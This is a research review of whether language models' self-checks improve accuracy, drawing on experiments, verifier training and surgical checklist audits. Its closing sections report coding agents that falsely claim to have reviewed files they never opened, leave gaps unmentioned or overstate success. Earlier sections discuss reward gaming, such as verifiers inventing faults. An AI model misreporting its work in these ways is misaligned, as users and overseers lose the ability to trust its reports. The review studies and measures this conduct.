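Li and colleagues also cut traces short at one of the selected steps and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. However, they used the selected step where the correct answer was most probable, which gave this cut an advantage whether or not the later text was useful. They also compared it with other cuts rather than with the complete trace.

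The paper's better test kept the trace at full length but replaced the words of one selected step with words from another trace. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing a different step lowered it by about 2 points, so the words of the selected steps do seem to have mattered less. But replacing any single step had little effect, perhaps because traces repeat information and the model could find it elsewhere. On one set of logic puzzles, however, replacing a selected step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

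### Removing the checks

Checks have at least some effect on accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so it made a quarter more errors. Allowing up to three candidate answers on questions that seemed likely to benefit reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.9 points.

Stopping a model at its first answer also prevents it from trying a different approach later. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) targeted only rechecks, in which a model goes over a result it already has. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Whenever a small program detected the start of a recheck, it inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking.

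Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces of three models by 11–13% and lowered their average accuracy by 1.4–2.5 points. Some of this loss may come from the inserted sentence, which tells the model that a result is fine even though it may be wrong.

Long and colleagues then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar ones in a collection of 10,000 had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, while traces became 8–9% shorter. The rises are too small to count as improvements, since two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems each and results on single sets moved by up to four points. Still, the selective method avoided most or all of the loss from suppressing every recheck, as expected if a minority of rechecks are useful and the collection helps to identify them. Long and colleagues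 report in their abstract savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on one problem set, where accuracy fell slightly, and the selective method saved at most 16.8%.

### Planting an error

Most of the answers in these removal tests were already right, so many of the checks had no error to catch. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four open-weight models.

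On school maths problems, the three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the mistake in under 6% of cases. Yet in 55–78% of cases, their working reached a wrong answer and they then gave the right one. In one example, the working ended at $20, but the model answered $18. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the mistake far more often, in 42.7% of cases on the school problems and 81.9% on a harder set.

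A model can therefore recover from an error without writing a check. Phan and colleagues still saw these silent recoveries when they hid the question and left only the faulty working, which suggests that models do not always recover by ignoring their working and solving the problem again.

They also compared the activations during these recoveries with those during ordinary answers, and used the average difference to steer the models. Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on the school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find mistakes in other solutions, although it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct ones. This difference in activations therefore affects how well a model detects errors, whether or not the model writes about them.

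Models recovered from their own errors much less often than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues give a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but that is a share of all questions, including those where the working was right. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in its working on 17.5% of the school problems and silently recovered on 1.9%, or about 11% of the problems where its working was wrong. That is still far below the rate for planted errors, probably because a model's own errors are more often misunderstandings than arithmetic slips.

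Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct its own wrong answer. They cut the trace after that answer and told the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62, so they could fix most of these errors. But telling a model to look for the cause of a failure hints that its answer is wrong. The study also didn't compare the instruction with a plain second attempt, and it couldn't measure how often the instruction would make a correct answer wrong, because every case started with a wrong answer.

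These experiments can show whether there was an error to find and whether removing a check matters, but they don't fully distinguish a check that missed an error from one whose words had no effect. Editing the check could do that. Suppose a meal costs $18, but a model answers $20, rechecks the sum and keeps its answer. Researchers could rewrite the check so that it correctly arrives at $18, then let the model continue. If the model now answers $18, the words of a check can change its answer, and the original check probably failed because it repeated the mistake. If it still answers $20, the words probably had no effect. The researchers would also have to put wrong results into checks of right answers, to test whether the model just copies the last number in its working.

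## Self-checking with tests, tools or a trained checker

A model that rechecks a restaurant bill can run the prices through a calculator program instead of rereading its own working. It is then likely to catch any arithmetic mistake it made.

The best evidence that self-checking raises accuracy comes mostly from checks that differ from the first attempt. The model can get new information by running code, searching the web or using a proof checker. Developers can also train the model to judge answers, which can help even without new information.

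The most reliable new information comes from a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Seed-Prover, a system that writes proofs for such a checker, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But most work that people want checked isn't written in a formal language.

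### A loop with mathematical tools

An early method, *CRITIC* (2023), set the pattern for checking with tools. The model writes an answer, then critiques it using tools such as a search engine. If the critique turns up no errors, the process stops. Otherwise the model revises the answer and critiques it again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

*BiVerify* is a more elaborate loop for mathematics that uses programs to do algebra and check conditions. Suppose a problem asks for every solution of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, and the model answers 2.

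1. The model works backwards from its answer. It lists the conditions the answer must meet and has a program substitute 2 into the equation. The result is 0, so the answer passes.
2. The model then works forwards through its solution, splitting it into claims and checking whether each follows from the problem and the earlier claims. Because the question asks for every value, one claim is that there are no others. A program solves the equation and returns 2 and 3, so this claim fails.
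3. The model adds 3 to its answer. The earlier pass applied to the old answer, so the system cancels it.
4. The system repeats the forward check and then the backward one. It accepts an answer only when the same version has passed both.

The programs only calculate, so the model still chooses what to test and decides whether the answer has passed. If a check fails and the model decides the check was wrong, it rewrites the check and keeps the answer.

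On 170 competition problems, with seven combinations of model and reasoning mode, this loop raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. It corrected 261 of the wrong answers (40.3%) and made 22 of the right ones wrong (4.1%). At those rates, review raises accuracy only if it starts below about 91%. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning, started and finished at 88.8%. Its accuracy fell to 81.8% with a checklist prompt and to 86.5% with a prompt to reflect on its answer.

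The tools may not account for all of the average gain. A rival method that also ran Python programs reached only 50.3%, less than the 52.2% that Self-Refine reached with no tools. BiVerify's loop also produced an average gain of 29 points in the four settings where the model gave its first answer without extended reasoning, but only 8 points in the three with it. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 22.9% to 70.6% without extended reasoning and from 50.6% to 66.5% with it. Part of the gain therefore probably came from making the model work on the problem for longer.

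More rounds also carry some risk. Besides the 261 lasting corrections, the loop corrected another 27 wrong answers and then made them wrong again.

### What CorrectBench found

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 self-correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Some were intrinsic, some used external tools or searches, and some relied on fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The benchmark used about 100 questions from each of seven collections, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

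The most useful comparison is between two versions of Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on its own failures and tries again. The version with external tools scored between 7.6 and 22.2 points higher than the version without them on all six collections where both ran. The version without tools did worse than no review at all on five of the six. But Reflexion was designed to use outside feedback, so removing the tools may have hurt it more than it would hurt other methods. Self-Refine, which uses no tools, improved accuracy on every collection where it ran.

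The reported averages overstate how much self-correction helps. For most collections, the averages match the individual results only if Reflexion without tools is left out. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reported average gain is 5.0 points, but including that version of Reflexion reduces it to about 2.9.

The largest gains are on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the average score without review was 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score 25%, yet Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly capable model, scored 9.9%. Either the models didn't see the options or many first answers were unusable. If the answers were unusable, the review may have been repairing them rather than finding scientific errors.

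Tie and colleagues also measured how often review corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard datasets. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions about its own draft, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which searches for outside evidence and edits the draft to fit it, corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. The search seems to have both increased corrections and reduced spoiled answers, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

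These checks cost extra computing and time. The table shows the cost of several methods on 150 MATH problems.

| Method | Outside information | Average tokens | Model calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0% |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 1,460 | 3.5 | 72.8% |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 1,712 | 4.0 | 74.5% |
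| RARR | Yes | 533 | 2.0 | 76.3% |
| RATT | Yes | 2,185 | 3.0 | 78.7% |

RATT, which looks up information while it reasons, got about 15 more problems right than answering without review, but used nearly three times as many tokens. RARR's token count is lower than that for one unreviewed answer, so it probably leaves out the tokens used for the first draft. The two versions of Reflexion differ by only two or three problems here, much less than in the main comparison, so it is uncertain how much tools help.

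The fine-tuned methods are the hardest to judge because Tie and colleagues compared four different models with a single baseline. SuperCorrect scored 84.3% on school maths problems, 27.6 points above that baseline, while another fine-tuned method scored 15.6 points below it. SuperCorrect used a model already specialised in mathematics, so its lead may have little to do with learning to correct errors.

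### Training a model to correct itself

A better test of training compares the same model before and after. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* for SCoRe, an early method from Google DeepMind, testing Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. The review prompt included a warning that there "might be an error" in the solution, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes.

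Training on examples of successful correction didn't reliably teach models to correct their own answers. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both the first and second answers were right, one version of the model stopped changing its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led to few changes. A model can earn full reward on the second attempt by getting the first one right and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes.

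SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The model then can't raise its score just by improving its first answer. In the second stage, SCoRe rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

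*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *α* sets the size of the bonus. With *α* = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 and spoiling a right one earns −1. A trivial edit to a wrong answer earns nothing.

This formula rewards a correction more than being right both times, which earns 2, so a model could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

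After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Training raised the recovery rate from about 10% to 14.5% and cut the harm rate from 30% to about 2%. The model became somewhat better at fixing errors, but most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

### Rewarding only the judgement

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and rewarded a model only for checking its answers, not for solving problems. The model answered maths questions, and a program used the answer key to label each answer right or wrong. The model then received a question with one of its own answers and had to classify the answer as right or wrong. It earned a reward only if its classification matched the label.

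A model in this position could earn a high reward by approving everything whenever most of its answers were right. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every training batch, so approving everything would be correct only half the time. They also drew the answers from many questions and dropped questions that the model had never answered correctly.

They trained three small Qwen models either to solve problems or to judge answers, and then tested both versions on solving problems.

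| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems and wrote much less. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%, but for the 3-billion-parameter model it gave 29.4%, slightly below training on judgement alone.

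Training the models to judge solutions also made them better at judging. The smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems left that accuracy at about 46%. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved almost as much at judging from learning to solve (4.4 points) as from learning to judge (5.0 points).

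Most of this benefit appears in the model's ordinary answers, without a separate review. The training may still have improved the checks that models make as they work. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partly finished reasoning, the model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve. Using its verdicts to help choose among several answers added between 0 and 3.4 points, and the 3.4-point gain came from one problem on a 30-question test. The study covers only small models and mathematics, where an answer key can supply the labels.

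### Checking the checker

A proof can't be graded by its final answer alone, because the whole argument has to be right. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (seriously flawed). They then trained a model, called a verifier, to list a proof's faults and grade it. The verifier received more reward the closer its grade was to the mathematician's.

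Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 for a fault that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, which reads the proof and the first verifier's report and judges whether the faults are real and justify the grade. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by this judgement, so inventing a fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality score of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. But those scores came from the second verifier, so they aren't independent evidence of how many invented faults remained.

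The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, had the opposite fault. Before Shao and colleagues trained it to grade itself, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made it write a proof followed by its own critique and grade, and rewarded it with

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × grading accuracy × critique quality.

The verifier supplies the proof grade. Grading accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the generator's grade and the verifier's, and critique quality measures whether the reported faults are real. A generator that writes a worthless proof and grades it as perfect scores 0. If it grades the proof as worthless and identifies the faults, it can score 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The generator therefore scores highest by repairing a fault, but reporting one it can't repair still raises its score.

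After this training, the same model could write proofs and check them. On the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

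These scores show that the complete system works very well, but not how much checking contributed. Shao and colleagues found that proofs improved with more rounds of self-checking and revision, but they graded that comparison with their own verifier. A generator trained to satisfy a verifier might learn which errors the verifier misses, so the experts' grades are better evidence.

### Repeated checks on olympiad problems

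General-purpose models can also gain a lot from checking without tools or special training as verifiers. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did this with prompts alone. The model wrote a solution and improved it once. It then acted as a strict grader, listing any errors or gaps without trying to fix them. An optional step removed mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revised its solution, and the process repeated until a solution passed five checks or the system gave up.

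The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, which Huang and Yang report as about 85.7%. The models' earlier scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively, even though each had written 32 solutions to every problem and chosen its best. An outside group, MathArena, then tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university competition held after Huang and Yang released their code. The score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%.

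This is intrinsic self-correction, and it worked much better than most of the earlier examples. The problems were hard enough to leave many errors to fix, and the prompt had the grader check each step instead of judging whether the solution looked right. The pipeline also gave the models more time to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its reasoning allowance on the first attempt, and every later step gave it a fresh one. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times where necessary. They didn't test the models with the same amount of computing but no grader.

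Requiring a proof to pass five checks can make acceptance much stricter. If a grader misses a certain flaw 30% of the time and its errors are independent, the flaw gets through all five checks only about 0.2% of the time. But a grader that passes a sound proof 90% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, so getting a sound proof accepted takes more attempts. And if the grader is prone to the same error that caused the flaw, it may miss the flaw in all five checks.

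### How good a checker has to be

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved that even a poor checker can help under certain conditions. In their simplified setting, a problem takes a fixed number of steps. The model proposes a step and judges it, then keeps it or discards it and tries again. If it keeps a wrong step, the final answer will be wrong.

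Let the false acceptance rate be the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate the share of right steps that it rejects. Leaving aside the extreme cases, checking improves accuracy if and only if

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate < 1.

To improve accuracy, a checker has to accept right steps more often than wrong ones. A checker that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 1 and a false rejection rate of 0, so it changes nothing.

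Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checking, it gets all five right about 33% of the time. Now add a bad checker that accepts 40% of wrong steps and rejects 30% of right ones. Of every 100 proposed steps, it accepts 56 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 87.5% of accepted steps are right. The chance of getting all five right rises to about 51%, but the model has to propose about eight steps on average instead of five.

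For a model that is usually right, this condition is much easier to meet than the one for reviewing a finished answer, because wrongly rejecting good work does less harm. In an ordinary review, the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Yu and colleagues' setting, it discards a right step and tries again until the checker accepts one, which takes more time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

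That depends on three strong assumptions: the model has unlimited tries, its chance of proposing a right step stays the same after each rejection, and the checker's error rates don't change. Real models often repeat their mistakes. If the model in the example kept proposing the same wrong step, and the checker judged it afresh each time, the checker would have a 92% chance of accepting it within five tries. Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter when a rejection is a sign that the model is struggling with the problem.

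Yu and colleagues also tested very small models on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking each step usually improved accuracy, except in the smallest models. Reinforcement learning then made the models reject fewer correct multiplication steps but accept more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that false rejections do more harm during training because they use up a limited number of attempts. The models scored higher without becoming better checkers overall, which is early evidence that training can reward a result that depends on a check without improving the check itself.

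### Weak tests and shared errors

A test can pass and still be weak evidence that the work is right. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe two attempts by an AI agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the two outputs. In the failed one, it could also have truthfully reported running a test, but it had created a new database and never confirmed on the real one that the outputs matched.

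Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to judge such attempts without special training. A conventional judge, scoring from 1 to 5, gave these two attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. Their verifier uses a 20-point scale and averages over the model's likely scores, which removes ties. It preferred the successful attempt in 77 trials and the failed one in 23.

Choosing the best of several attempts in this way helped modestly on three benchmarks. On a test of computer tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time with one attempt and 86.5% when the verifier chose from five. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On a set of software repairs, the verifier chose among attempts by three models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone. On medical record tasks, accuracy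 rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

Asking the same verifier again brings diminishing returns. Averaging sixteen judgements instead of using one raised the verifier's accuracy in comparing two attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging removes random variation, but on harder examples the judgements tend to share the same bias. A tool won't remove a shared error either when the model gives it the wrong problem. If a model takes "positive whole numbers" to include zero and passes that condition to an algebra program, the program will work correctly and still confirm the wrong answer. Even Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement it received, which may not be what the person asked.

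Searches can introduce errors too. Tie and colleagues attributed 22.0% of failed corrections on science and maths questions to outdated or incorrect evidence that the model had retrieved. In their tests, scores on school maths problems were also 9 points lower with CRITIC than without any review.

Many tasks have no easy way to test whether an answer is true. The methods that trained models to judge answers needed an answer key or expert grades, which are hard to get for a business forecast or a disputed diagnosis. Some tasks are only partly testable. A model with a search tool can quickly find out whether a cited article exists, but it has to read and interpret the article to decide whether it supports a claim.

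## Reports of checking compared with the checking done

In the experiments on self-checking, researchers knew whether a check had taken place because they ran it themselves or could read the log. An editor who asks an author about a citation, or a manager who reads a hospital's checklist forms, has only a report of the check. To find out how accurate such reports are, researchers need a record of the same work from another source.

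### Surgical checklists on video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used complete video and audio recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room to see which of the 28 items on the surgical checklist each team covered. They compared this with the electronic medical record, where a nurse ticks the items off. Teams covered an average of 47% of the items on video, but the record showed 89% as done.

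Part of the difference comes from how the study counted checks rather than from false ticks. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, for example, but almost never mentioned it. They also counted the needles and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. Giving full credit for these three items would raise the observed figure by about nine percentage points, which leaves most of the gap.

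Silent or early checks are less likely to explain the discrepancies in some other items. Nurses recorded a sign-out for 42 of the 45 operations, but teams performed one in only 36. Nurses ticked the team introductions in 43 operations, but the researchers heard them in only three. Colleagues who had already worked together that day may have seen no need to introduce themselves, but then nurses should have left the box empty. Nurses also left the identity check unticked in six operations, although every team had confirmed the patient's identity before the anaesthetic.

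This probably happened because the nurses ticked some items as a group, like the nuclear plant operators who performed several steps before ticking any of them. In 31 operations, the nurses ticked the same five items from the start of the checklist, and in the other 14 they ticked none of the five. These items were the risk of the patient inhaling stomach contents, the need for antibiotics, the expected blood loss, the display of scans, and the check of the anaesthesia machine. On video, teams discussed the first item in 30 operations, the second in five, the third in two, and the last two in one each.

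At the Vienna hospital where 93% of charts held a checklist form, Bekos and colleagues found a fully ticked form for only 23 of 103 operations (22% of operations, or 24% of forms). A manager could therefore report very high or very low compliance from the same charts by counting either all forms or only complete ones. Neither figure shows what the teams did, because nobody watched the operations. A single empty box made a form incomplete, and it could mean a skipped check or a forgotten tick. Bekos and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that staff would tick off a routine they hadn't followed, but the Copenhagen recordings make that look too optimistic.

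Staff have also described false ticks. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011. Several said colleagues marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. One surgeon thought nurses did this because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". Another said people considered the list complete if they had done part of it. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so the interviews can't show how common false ticks were, but they do suggest why some happened.

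Direct observation in more hospitals found a similar gap. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports on 854 operations at ten hospitals, which staff observed without telling the teams. In an earlier survey, over 90% of the Colorado hospitals that responded had reported using the checklist. Teams nearly always confirmed the right patient and procedure (95–99% of cases), but they discussed the expected blood loss in only 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. The hospitals' survey answers may still have been true, since teams can use a checklist without completing every item.

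### A trial of a checklist for authors

Journals also ask authors to report on their own work. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist made their papers follow the guidelines more closely.

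Researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE to the usual process or to a checklist group, in which authors were asked to give the page where they had addressed each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained reviewers then scored them without knowing which group they came from.

No paper in either group met every requirement. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the group that was not asked for a checklist and 39.5% in the group that was. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. The share of papers that gave enough detail about how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Yet a journal that counted completed checklists would have recorded 91% compliance with its request, because authors had submitted one for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the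 checklist group.

The trial could have missed modest benefits, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large ones, such as an increase from 30% to 50% on a single item. In a later, unplanned comparison, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group. The scoring was also strict, and reviewers often disagreed on some of the questions, but most papers were far from compliant even on a generous interpretation.

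It may matter that the one clear improvement was in something authors could easily add. An author can report the cage temperature without embarrassment, but filling in the item on random assignment may mean admitting that the animals weren't randomly assigned.

The trial doesn't show how many checklists were false, because an author could honestly have written that the manuscript didn't cover an item. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at what authors had claimed, though in far fewer papers. Of 250 animal studies from 2018, 18 stated that they followed the ARRIVE guidelines, and none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a checklist, and some entries did not match the paper.

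### Agents that report on their own reviews

A coding agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by opening files and running commands, then writes a final report for the user. The agent's software logs each command and its result, so researchers have a record of every task, similar to the Copenhagen recordings, without having to watch hours of video.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, which compares these logs with the agents' reports. It has five review tasks: auditing security, inspecting computer infrastructure, deciding whether to release payment software, reviewing mathematical proofs, and planning from a software team's backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, and each of the main models can handle all the text in them at once. Agents are asked to report how they scoped their review and are not pressured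 to exaggerate.

The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The test for whether an agent had read a file was very lenient. An agent "touched" a file if a command returned at least one line that appeared only in that file. A search that returned one such line from each of 240 proofs would count as touching all 240. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents touched every file, they had read less than half of the lines. This leniency makes the failures more convincing, because an agent that didn't touch a file had seen none of the lines unique to it.

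Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each report with the list of touched files. In 152 of the 774 runs, the agent reported that its review was incomplete. In 213, it didn't mention the gap, and in 409 it explicitly claimed to have read files that it hadn't touched. The researchers call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading.

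| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review | Highest possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
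| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

The last column assumes that every agent that touched all the files also claimed a full review.

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no response. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, because these figures combine all five, and a task with more material could lead agents both to skip files and to miss defects. But skipping material clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the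 defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects, even more than the agents that made false claims, but their users at least had a reason to check the rest. Agents that truthfully claimed to have touched every file still missed about a third of the defects.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents and prohibited the rest from delegating. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. However, the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

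These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. A user who asks an agent to review three short files should expect far fewer gaps. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results for Claude models look worse.

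### What a claim of full review is worth

At most 47% of the claims of full review were true. Agents made 409 false claims, and 366 agents touched all the files. Even if all 366 claimed a full review, only 366 of the 775 claims would be true.

A likelihood ratio separates the value of the claim from how often agents do the work. It divides the chance of seeing the claim after a complete review by the chance of seeing it after an incomplete one:

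likelihood ratio = P(claim | complete) / P(claim | incomplete).

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the claim provides no information, because it's just as likely either way. Here the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is 409/774, or 0.528, so the ratio is at most 1.89.

A reader can multiply the odds that a review was complete, as estimated before reading the report, by the likelihood ratio. In OverclaimBench those odds were 366 to 774, or 0.47, a probability of 32%. Multiplying by 1.89 gives odds of 0.89, a probability of 47%, so the claim raises the probability by at most 15 percentage points. If only 80% of the complete reviews came with the claim, the ratio would be about 1.5 and the probability 42%.

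The same ratio also has little effect in easier settings. If agents completed 90% of reviews, a claim with a ratio of 1.89 would raise the probability of completion from 90% to about 94%. Nearly all of the reader's confidence would come from knowing that agents usually finish such tasks. The claim would raise the probability from 32% to 95% only if agents made it in at most 2.5% of their incomplete reviews, rather than 52.8%.

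The result also depends on what counts as a full review. In 220 runs (19.3%), agents read every line that the researchers could trace. If a user takes "full review" to mean reading all of those lines, at most 220 claims were true and at least 409 were false, and the 47% falls to 35%.

Grok-4.6's reviews show why a reader can't rely on the absence of a warning. It made only eight false claims in 82 incomplete reviews, so its explicit claims had a likelihood ratio of up to about 10, but in 54 of the 82 it didn't mention the gap. Across all the models, a reader who assumed a review was complete unless the agent reported otherwise would have been right at most 37% of the time.

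A tick on the Copenhagen checklist can be even less informative. Agreement figures from Møller and colleagues imply that nurses ticked the item on inhaling stomach contents in 21 of the 30 operations where the team discussed it (70%) and in 10 of the 15 where it didn't (67%). The resulting likelihood ratio of 1.05 is a rough estimate, since it comes from only 45 operations, but it gives no sign that the tick depended on the discussion.

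### Reports from other coding work

OverclaimBench used tasks built to require thorough reading. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead took reports from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. They compared 435 reports with the earlier conversation and commands, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true by luck.

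The 37.2% measures something different from the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs with a false claim of full review, although the two figures are close. A report in Yang and colleagues' sample could contain many claims, and one wrong number was enough to include it in the 162.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims from other sessions in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent overstated its success. In only 3.8% did it misstate whether or when an action had happened, or what the action had changed. False claims about actions are probably more common than that, because it is easier for a user to notice that a program still crashes than that an agent never opened a file.

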